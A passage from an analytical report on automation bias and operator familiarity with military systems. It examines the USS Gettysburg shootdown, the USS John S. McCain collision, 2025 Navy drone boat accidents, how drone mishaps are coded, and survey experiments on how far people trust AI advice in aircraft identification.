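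Poor communication helps explain the Gettysburg incident. The ship was in charge of the strike group's air defence, yet it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group and took no part in planning that night's air strikes. Its crew thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain had been surprised to learn that strike aircraft were now defending the ships, and called superiors to object. Earlier joint training had rushed through a list, and one official complained that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration." The crew was unfamiliar with other people's habits and plans, which can happen even when a crew knows its own weapon very well.

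Air Force Times reports that the carrier's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first shot. The delay mattered less than its length suggests. Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so a prompt order would at best have spared the second jet.

The investigation still held Gettysburg's captain responsible. It found that the decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available", and neither responsible nor prudent. It found that the captain had lost track of the situation, partly for reasons beyond their control, and that the team was unable to help. A better-informed team might have changed the decision, but the captain could have questioned the target even without knowing that IFF had failed, because other evidence pointed to a friendly aircraft. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff,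 admitted failing to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

The consequences for the captain are unclear. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, whereas The Washington Times describes the departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published its disciplinary decisions.

### What the Navy fixed

The Navy told reporters that it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem. It also started 15 training initiatives through the centre that trains its surface ship crews for combat.

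Fixing IFF is the more dependable remedy for this accident, since sailors do not need to know about a fault that no longer exists. It will not protect against the next fault, which the crew will still need to learn about promptly. It is unclear from the public accounts whether any of the 15 initiatives covers handovers between shifts or practice with degraded equipment, so it is hard to judge their value from their number alone.

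U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little integrated training, weak cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (roughly, crew members speaking up when something looks wrong). It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Someone who read only this summary would think that the accident was almost entirely due to problems with training and teamwork, even though the Navy later spent tens of millions of dollars on the software.

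### The Army and the Navy compared

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can train its crews into automation bias or out of it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. The Navy, on their account, preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a target, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is running automatically. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the IFF equipment might well be "functioning improperly". The Vincennes case shows that the Navy's approach also has risks.

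The contrast is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it can't show how that crew was trained. The Navy may have become more sceptical because of the accident.

Under the manual, sailors who get no correct IFF reply should send aircraft to look at the contact, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A crew could therefore doubt its IFF and still shoot down a friendly jet by following this rule. There is no sign that Gettysburg's crew was following the 1991 manual. Even so, scepticism about IFF protects friendly aircraft only if crews must hold fire when they get no reply, and holding fire could be fatal if the contact is a missile.

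In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) put less weight on differences between services. They catalogued 28 air defence systems worldwide and studied four sets of failures in detail: Iran Air 655, the Patriot friendly-fire cases, and the losses of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. In their view, automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They fear that armed forces have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to.

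Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, they must understand the situation around them, and they must be able to question the system's choices instead of trusting it too much. Operators should also be able to call off an attack. Bode and Watts say training is necessary for all this but "not a panacea".

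Gettysburg fits these conditions well. Its crew did not know about a weakness affecting the system that night and had a poor picture of which aircraft were in the air. Vincennes fits the argument about passive supervision less well. Its crew was talking, steering, shooting and issuing warnings all at once, so the failure looks more like overload than idleness.

Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong in each, so the cases can show how control fails but not how often. They also support a treaty on autonomous weapons and published with a campaign group, Drone Wars UK. That does not undermine their three conditions, but their claim that human control is becoming meaningless also needs evidence from ordinary operations.

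### Does training culture explain the Navy's record?

The Gettysburg shootdown makes it harder to see the Navy's record as one terrible accident under extreme stress, followed by decades of success. That view was still plausible when Kahn and colleagues published in November 2024, a month before the shootdown. The Gettysburg's crew trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks, which a culture of doubt should prevent.

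More than 30 Navy warships had taken part in about two years of fighting, and Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by the time of the shootdown. That count is not directly comparable with Patriot's 11 engagements, two of which were mistaken shootdowns, because it covers attempted attacks rather than decisions to fire. The comparison makes the Navy look many times safer, but many of the attacks may have involved no friendly aircraft nearby and so no chance of this error.

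The two services also differ in many ways besides training. A cruiser has a larger team in its combat information centre than a Patriot battery has in its truck, and it often works with aircraft from its own carrier, whereas the Patriot batteries of 2003 had a coalition's aircraft overhead. Any of these differences could make the services' accident rates differ even if both trained their crews identically.

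Training culture may affect the kind of mistake crews make more than the number. Patriot's software displayed a false missile, and its crews believed it. On Vincennes, crew members themselves introduced the error by reporting that the aircraft was descending, and on Gettysburg the crew erred when the equipment failed to identify a friendly aircraft. But this pattern rests on two accidents in each service, and the Navy's two were 36 years apart. As with Patriot, the published inquiries do not record how often crews correctly held fire.

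## Ship steering, drone boats and remotely piloted aircraft

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and the collision killed ten sailors. The crew believed they had lost steering, but it worked throughout, and control of it had moved to the next console. The sea was calm, and the accident was not complicated by combat or equipment failure, as the air defence cases were.

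### Five places to steer from

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, a set of touch screens that the Navy had installed the year before. *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official inquiry by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five stations that could steer the ship. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side on the bridge. The helmsman usually controlled both steering and speed, but the lee helmsman took over speed in crowded waters.

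In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved from one station to another only after sailors at both pressed a button. In backup manual mode, sailors at any station could take over the steering without the agreement of those at the station that had it. This made sense in an emergency, because sailors elsewhere could steer the ship if an attack destroyed the bridge.

The captain often used backup manual mode because he distrusted the computer. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017. Most concerned the steering, and crews had found that such alerts were mainly false alarms. Captains of other ships told him that they also preferred backup manual mode. But this mode removed the two-person check on transfers of steering control, and Miller and colleagues write that this danger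 was not clear to him.

The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, whereas the McCain's captain distrusted his ship's automation, with good reason. But he switched to a mode whose risks he did not fully know, and which in that respect was no safer.

### Three minutes in the Singapore Strait

At 5:19 a.m., the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and manage the speed at the same time, so he ordered the lee helmsman to take over the speed. During the handover, control of the steering shifted as well. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that a sailor had transferred it unintentionally.

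Each console displayed the name of the station in control, but only in a small box of green text. Neither sailor noticed that the name had changed. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the transfer had also centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding it a few degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to drift left.

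A second misunderstanding made the turn much sharper. The controls for the ship's two propeller shafts were normally linked, or "ganged", so that changing the speed of one also changed the other, but the handover had unlinked them. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the right one stayed at its old speed for another 68 seconds. The captain later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudder centred while his ship swung left.

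The crew could have returned steering to the bridge console by pressing the red emergency button on it. The NTSB concluded that doing so when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The helmsman didn't press the button because he thought it would send control to the backup station at the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped that step of the emergency procedure because she believed the ship was already in backup manual mode.

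The button's official name, "emergency override to manual", may have added to the confusion. The name suggests a change of mode, but the crew needed the button's other effect, taking control from every other station. Like Patriot's "unknown" switch, the button had an effect that its label did not make obvious.

When the stern station finally took control, a sailor on the bridge pressed the bridge button, believing this would help the transfer, but it returned the steering to the bridge. Control moved between stations three times in 16 seconds, and a brief, sharp left rudder from the stern station turned the ship further towards the tanker. The tanker hit the McCain's left side three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's first report.

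### What the crew had learned

The helmsman had joined the Navy in February 2017 and had steered the ship alone only six times. He could remember splitting the steering and speed controls only once or twice. The lee helmsman was on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different controls, and so was the boatswain's mate who supervised both sailors.

All three held the Navy's qualification for their posts. In *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the official investigations, Soule notes that the captain signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card on the day the mate arrived, before he had used the McCain's bridge equipment at sea. The ship's version of the qualification standard did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer of steering or engine control, so a sailor could meet it without ever having done what the captain ordered that morning.

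The ship's operating procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, and the technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator meant. The chief petty officer who trained the crew had himself received between 30 minutes and an hour of instruction on the system. The US Navy acknowledged in *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017) that nobody on the bridge watch, including the captain, had proper training in using the console when steering failed.

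Both the sailors on loan from another ship and permanent members of the crew misunderstood the system, according to the NTSB report, as quoted by TechSpot. The investigators took this as a sign of a wider problem with qualification and training.

### How much was unfamiliarity?

The first error may not have come from unfamiliarity, since someone who knew the system well could still have touched the wrong part of the screen. All three sailors denied touching any control that would have moved the steering, and investigators never established who did. They ruled out a malfunction because the system's logs showed none.

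The evidence for unfamiliarity is much stronger for the three minutes that followed. Several people were trying to regain control, which they could have done by pressing one button. A crew that knew what the button did would probably have pressed it.

Fatigue also contributed. The 14 people on watch on the bridge had averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB found that tiredness, particularly the lee helmsman's, had impaired their response. Nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatched shaft speeds for over a minute, although investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read the shaft speeds from almost anywhere on the bridge. A rested crew might have noticed the mismatch or the green text sooner, but the helmsman still would not have known what the button did.

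The NTSB also concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. The captain, too, made decisions that did not depend on knowing the console. His second-in-command and navigator had advised him to bring in a larger, more specialised team before entering the strait, but he wanted the crew to get more sleep. He also rearranged the controls while other ships were close by.

The NTSB and the Navy disagreed about which of these causes was the main one. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. In its 2017 statement, the Navy mainly blamed complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures, and treated poor knowledge of the console as a major contributing factor. The crew did skip the first step of the emergency procedure, which supports the Navy's claim about failure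 to follow procedures, but there was no written procedure for transferring control.

The Navy also prosecuted the chief petty officer, partly for failing to "gain a proper understanding" of the system. He had cleared the borrowed sailors for duty without proper training, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Because of his plea, no court had to decide how far his own hour of instruction excused him. The captain pleaded guilty to the same offence after the Navy dropped a homicide charge. The Navy also removed five commanders above the captain, including four admirals, but Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anybody who had developed or deployed the navigation system. This case fits Elish's argument about moral crumple zones better than the Patriot cases do.

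### From touch screens back to levers

The Navy first warned every destroyer that control could move between stations by accident, and it required captains to have one sailor steer and another manage the speed whenever they used the system. The McCain's captain had ordered this same arrangement. His order was reasonable, but the crew did not know how to carry it out safely. About a year later, the Navy began requiring captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

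The NTSB wanted the Navy to go further. Its seven recommendations included using computer-assisted steering on destroyers with this system except in emergencies, and requiring sailors to demonstrate every function of the console, including transfers. Using computer-assisted steering would restore the two-person check even if a crew had forgotten why it mattered.

The Navy also changed the hardware. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that physical throttles were the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, called the touch-screen helm "overly complex". According to Task & Purpose, the throttles were to complement the touch screens, not replace them. The Navy planned to fit the throttles to 32 existing destroyers as well as new ones.

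Physical throttles address only one of the McCain's two main problems. A sailor can see and feel that one lever is further forward than the other, which should make mismatched shafts easier to notice. But the levers do not show which station controls the rudder, so the crew still needs a clear display, the two-person check or a good understanding of the system to know that.

Navy engineers also wanted to put the same information in the same place on every ship of a class. This would especially help borrowed sailors, who otherwise have to search an unfamiliar screen for something as basic as the ship's heading.

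Sailors also had to learn the new controls. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes a week-long course in November 2022 for sailors from two destroyers. They practised on the throttles and new software in a laboratory before using them at sea, and gave the engineers daily feedback. The trainer on the McCain, by comparison, had received at most an hour of instruction.

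### Two drone boat accidents in 2025

At least three official reports cover the McCain accident. The public knows much less about two accidents in the summer of 2025, when the Navy was testing drone boats off California.

The AI Incident Database's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* (2025), which links to DefenseScoop's original story, dates the first accident to 23 June. The Navy stopped a test early and asked the Coast Guard to help rescue a boat captain from the water. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn, adds that the captain's support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea. The drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

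In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled one, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat drifting as the other approaches at high speed.

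Reuters verified video of the July collision. The published details of the June accident, and the explanation for both accidents, come from people who spoke anonymously. One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external control software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment.

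"Human error" could mean a wrong command, a bad setting, a missed warning or a decision to keep other boats moving near a stalled one. Even if an operator accidentally sent the command that made the towed boat accelerate, that operator could have known the boat well. Reuters does not report that poor training contributed to either accident, so neither accident is evidence of it.

The software explanation has slightly more support. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. But they too were anonymous, and the Pentagon can pause a contract without finding the supplier at fault.

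Janes reports that three of Saronic's drone boats have since struck the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas, the first American combat use of sea drones. Crews who now operate such boats could learn from an official account of the 2025 accidents whether they need to watch for a software fault, a confusing control or both.

### How investigators code a drone mishap

Military drone aircraft have a much longer accident record than drone boats, and investigators have sorted the causes into standard categories. The Pentagon uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: what the operator did, the conditions at the time, supervision, and the wider organisation. These levels divide into 20 categories, with more detailed codes below them. One mishap can receive several codes.

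An investigator could place parts of the McCain collision in at least five of the scheme's categories, although the NTSB did not use these codes in its findings.

| Level | Category | What an investigator might record |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Skill-based error | A sailor touched the wrong control |
| Preconditions | Technological environment | The screen did not make the change of station obvious |
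| Preconditions | Adverse physiological state | The crew was short of sleep |
| Supervision | Inadequate supervision | Senior staff cleared sailors without proper training |
| Organisation | Organisational processes | Written procedures left out the transfer of control |

None of the 20 categories is specifically for operators who did not understand the system. An unfamiliarity error could appear under acts, preconditions, supervision or organisation, depending on how far back the investigator traced it. A count of skill-based errors would leave out some unfamiliarity errors and include many slips by operators who knew what they should have done.

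### What the drone studies counted

The main early study is *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006), by Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues. It used HFACS to analyse 221 American military drone mishaps over ten years and found human causes related to operations in about 60% of them. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes an early generation of drones and control stations. It also includes many kinds of human error besides unfamiliarity, so it is not an estimate of unfamiliarity alone.

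In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) looked for recurring combinations of causes in 95 mishaps and safety incidents involving the Predator, an armed drone that the U.S. Air Force has since retired. This approach is more promising for studying unfamiliarity than listing causes separately, because it can link a confusing display to the wrong input that followed.

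*A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) uses newer official records of 88 mishaps between 2006 and 2011 in which investigators had identified human error. The mishaps involved the Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper. Over their service lives up to then, the Predator had 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours from all causes, and the Reaper had 4.58.

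The two aircraft fly differently, but crews controlled them from the same type of ground station, which Taranto treated as a natural experiment. If the aircraft strongly influenced the kinds of mistakes crews made, those mistakes should have differed between the two sets of mishaps. Taranto found no significant difference in human error and therefore argued that standards for human performance should apply to the control station, not the aircraft.

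Taranto's data cannot establish this argument, although it is plausible, since a drone crew knows the aircraft almost entirely through the station's screens and controls. Every crew used the same type of station, so the study could not test whether a different type would have changed their mistakes. With only 88 mishaps spread over 20 categories, the study could also have missed a real difference between the aircraft.

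### Why the counts rarely isolate unfamiliarity

Estimates of the share of drone mishaps due to human factors range from 21% to 68%. Some of this variation must reflect differences between aircraft, services and periods, but some comes from how the mishaps were coded. In Taranto's study, a specialist in aerospace medicine and an aerospace physiologist checked the original investigators' codes, and the agreement was moderate to good.

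Moderate agreement can hide a lot of disagreement about an uncommon cause. Suppose two coders each blame poor training for 10 of the same 100 mishaps, but only five mishaps are on both lists. Each coder would then reject half of the other's training cases. They would still agree about 90 of the 100 mishaps, because 85 are on neither list. By chance alone, they would agree about roughly 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the coders' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44, which researchers often call moderate.

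Mishap statistics can also omit near misses. The Air Force classifies mishaps by how much harm they do, so a confused crew that recovers without damaging anything may never be counted. Records of equipment problems can have similar gaps. The McCain's officers had identified the navigation system as a major problem by March 2017, but Miller and colleagues report that a Navy database of problems with major ship systems contained no mention of it until after the collision.

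Mishap counts also leave out successful interventions, as the Patriot figures did. A squadron might have few mishaps because its automation rarely surprises anyone, or because its crews are very good at recovering from surprises. Its commander would need to know which before shortening the training course.

The mishap totals also need to be compared with hours flown. Suppose crews in their first year account for 20 of 50 mishaps. If they fly 40% of the hours, their mishap rate is the same as that of other crews. If they fly 10% of the hours, their rate is six times as high. Even then, newcomers' weaker flying skills or worse shifts could explain some of the difference. To separate these effects from unfamiliarity with the system, an air force would have to record each crew's total flying experience and its time on the control station and software version in use, for uneventful flights as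 well as mishaps.

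## Survey experiments on familiarity with AI

In a survey experiment, researchers give thousands of people the same choice and control when the machine's advice is wrong. This lets them count how often people rightly ignore the advice, which mishap records rarely show. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn designed such an experiment about identifying an aircraft as a friend or an enemy, the decision that went wrong in the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns.

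### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the wings and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right.

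They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. After most answers they received a recommendation, "friendly" or "enemy", and could keep their answer or change it. In about one round in nine they received no advice, and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still being tested and trained. The AI was only a line of text, and no algorithm produced its advice.

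The survey assigned descriptions of the AI at random, so it gives good evidence that they had a small effect. Calling the AI extensively tested made respondents about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answer. But Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign people's knowledge of AI, so their best-known finding, which concerns that knowledge, is a correlation.

### A little knowledge

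Horowitz and Kahn scored each respondent's background in AI using answers to two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience such as programming. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to be more discerning. This pattern is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

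The results roughly followed this pattern. The table shows the estimated chance that a respondent would switch after advice from the AI.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise is better supported than the fall, because few respondents scored near the top of the combined scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Three quarters scored below about 0.31, and nobody scored above about 0.9. The published coefficients suggest that the 16% is a projection for someone with a perfect score. At 0.9, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

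Respondents who switched their answers may also have been correcting mistakes rather than showing automation bias. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested.

This trust was misplaced, because the advice was wrong about half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when choosing between friend and enemy. Respondents had no way to know that. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people online whether faces were real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was also wrong half the time. Participants were right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for an earlier group without guidance. Those who said they always used the guidance did worse than those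 who said they used it sometimes or never. Whether the guidance supposedly came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among respondents who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background led to the right answer, compared with nearly 70% of the switches by those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it, although they may also have been better at the task in other ways.

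### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, took the same survey. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed invitations to 529 cadets in the course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey.

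The main comparison is limited to advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where respondents could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% (229 rounds) | 45.1% (718 rounds) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

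The two sets of figures for following wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted probabilities come from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, about half the total. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8%, and the same calculation for the public gives 18.0%. Both are close to the model's figures, so adjusting for age, sex and other differences changed little. The adjusted probabilities are more useful because they estimate how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

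The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret, because the cadets' count of 229 seems too high. If the AI was right in about 258 of their rounds, they rejected nearly 90% of its correct advice. But they had answered 77% of the practice rounds correctly, and if they did as well in the easier rounds, correct advice would have contradicted their first answer only about 59 times. They could not have rejected it much more often than that.

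The likely explanation is how the study coded the answers. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching one's answer to match it, so a cadet who was already right and kept the answer seems to count as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They conclude that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public, and that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Neither conclusion is reliable if most of the recorded rejections came from participants whose first answer already matched the advice.

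### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education in AI and military decision-making probably helped, but say they cannot prove it. Their study compared people who had chosen, and been chosen by, a military academy with people who mostly had not. It did not train anyone or compare cadets before and after a course. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nevertheless presented the result as evidence that training works.

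The two groups differed in many other ways. The public sample came from nine countries, while West Point mainly trains Americans. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public, and 59% of the cadets were studying science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. After adjustment for age, sex, attitudes to AI, AI background and practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 61% lower than the public's. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 19% to 81% lower, but it excludes zero, so the difference between the groups seems real, whatever its cause.

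One possible reason the cadets and the public answered differently is that they were surveyed three years apart. The public answered in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot, and the cadets answered in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. The unchanged task is a good reason to compare how well people recognised aircraft, but a weaker reason to compare how readily they took an AI's advice, because three years of seeing chatbots make mistakes could have made anyone more cautious. They also argue that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups, but the comparison was supposed to test that.

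The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched public. This could make them less likely to follow wrong advice even if both groups had the same view of AI. Suppose everyone believes the AI is right 75% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own. When the AI disagrees with someone who is right 52% of the time, the AI is right in about 73% of cases, so that person should switch. When it disagrees with someone who is right 77% of the time, the AI is right in only about 47% of cases, so that person should keep their first answer.

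The model adjusts for practice scores to try to deal with this, but five rounds measure skill poorly. A person who guesses every time has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right. Skilled people also have less reason to switch, but they start with more right answers that bad advice can lead them to change. These opposite effects on the number of errors could partly cancel out, which may be why practice scores did not predict automation bias in the model.

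If a general education in AI protected the cadets, people with more AI background should have been less prone to the bias. The cadets scored much higher on the AI background index (0.41 versus 0.25), but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is limited evidence against the simplest version of the training explanation. The model assumed a straight-line relationship, so a curve like the one in the earlier survey could have gone undetected. West Point may also teach habits that the index does not measure, such as checking a recommendation before accepting it.

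The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that these cadets resisted wrong advice in this task, but weak evidence that their AI education was the reason. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could work, but that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now."

The cadets' results also may not apply to operators, because the cadets were students who had no weapon to supervise and nothing to lose by being wrong. The survey did not test whether people fail to act when the machine gives no alert. The main comparison also excluded the harder rounds, in which a key feature of the aircraft was hidden. Those rounds were the most like a Patriot operator's situation, because the person could not check the answer by looking.

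### What officers say they would trust

In other surveys, researchers ask military personnel directly whether they would trust AI. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the U.S. Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much control people had over it and how many civilians it killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, can show which features affect trust most.

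*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports officers' trust in AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when deaths were highest. Officers also trusted AI more when it was regulated internationally than when it was unregulated.

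A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, university students training to become officers. According to his *Trust but Verify* (Modern War Institute), these cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. This is compatible with the caution of the West Point cadets because the two surveys measured different things. A cadet could accept an inaccurate weapon because it helps to win the war and still check each of its recommendations.

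The gap between cadets and senior officers may reflect the officers' much longer experience in service. But the officers were also older, had been selected for promotion many times, and grew up with different technology. Lushenko describes the officers as a convenience sample that does not represent the American military.

Both groups were told how precise each system was, and the officers put more trust in the more precise ones. Real operators, however, often have to learn a weapon's reliability for themselves. Stated trust also may not predict what people do under pressure. The Patriot battalion that destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003 already knew that its radars produced false tracks and would presumably have rated the system poorly, but it still fired.

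### Military experiments with one system

In two experiments published in 2025, military participants worked with more than a line of text. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the seabed, and analysed the results of 36. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours and, in four sessions during that time, searched real sonar images to which the researchers had added artificial targets. In three of the sessions, software highlighted possible targets. As in real operations, it missed some targets and highlighted some harmless objects, and it did not explain its choices.

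As participants grew tired, the software helped them keep detecting targets about as accurately as before. But their trust in it fell, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether their answers were right. Confidence matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to check or destroy an object.

Smith and colleagues kept the software's behaviour the same throughout, so a change in its reliability cannot explain the loss of trust. Fatigue or familiarity might explain it, because participants became more tired and saw more of the software's mistakes as the hours passed. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, though it could have if a second group had used the software for as many sessions after normal sleep.

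*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, much longer experiment, in which 62 American military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre. A robot or human assistant helped each cadet with tasks such as validating targets and analysing threats. At the end, the cadets had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, even though more civilians would die.

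This advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one, nearly half of each group. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again.

These cadets were still swayed by the robot after three months with it, but the experiment does not show whether familiarity made them easier or harder to sway, because it had no comparison group of newcomers. The dilemma also had no agreed right answer, so a cadet who changed their mind was not necessarily showing automation bias. Some of the cadets' comments are more revealing. One called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice", a judgment about what one particular machine was good for that a general survey of attitudes to AI would miss.

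### Knowing about AI and knowing the weapon

One quiz question in Horowitz and Kahn's survey asked which types of AI there are, and the right answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. A Patriot operator could answer this correctly without knowing that the software might mistake a descending Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. Knowing about that problem might have saved the aircraft, but an operator who knew about it could still fail the quiz.

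None of the aircraft surveys could test this second kind of knowledge. Respondents were given a newly described adviser in each round, and its mistakes were random, so there was no pattern to learn. The surveys measure how people treat advice from an unfamiliar source. Their results might apply to an operator's first day with a new weapon, but they are little help in predicting how the operator will behave after a year of seeing its particular mistakes.

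General knowledge may still affect whether people use specific information. In the nine-country survey, respondents who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, while those who trusted AI more were noticeably more willing to follow the tested version. The West Point cadets switched nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for those still in training, but the matched members of the public treated both almost alike. The cadets' response is perhaps the study's best evidence of calibrated reliance.

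However, the cadets were responding only to a label. The adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as the other one. A good general education in AI should teach people to ask what the tests covered and how the system did in them. But the answers are specific to each weapon, and testers' findings may never reach the crews who operate it, as happened with Patriot.

The nine-country survey also gives a reason for caution about very short, general courses on AI. If a little knowledge does make people overconfident, a one-day introduction could move staff from wariness to too much trust. The survey cannot show that this would happen, because it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. Spending part of the day on the mistakes of the operators' own weapon would at least give them specific reasons for doubt.

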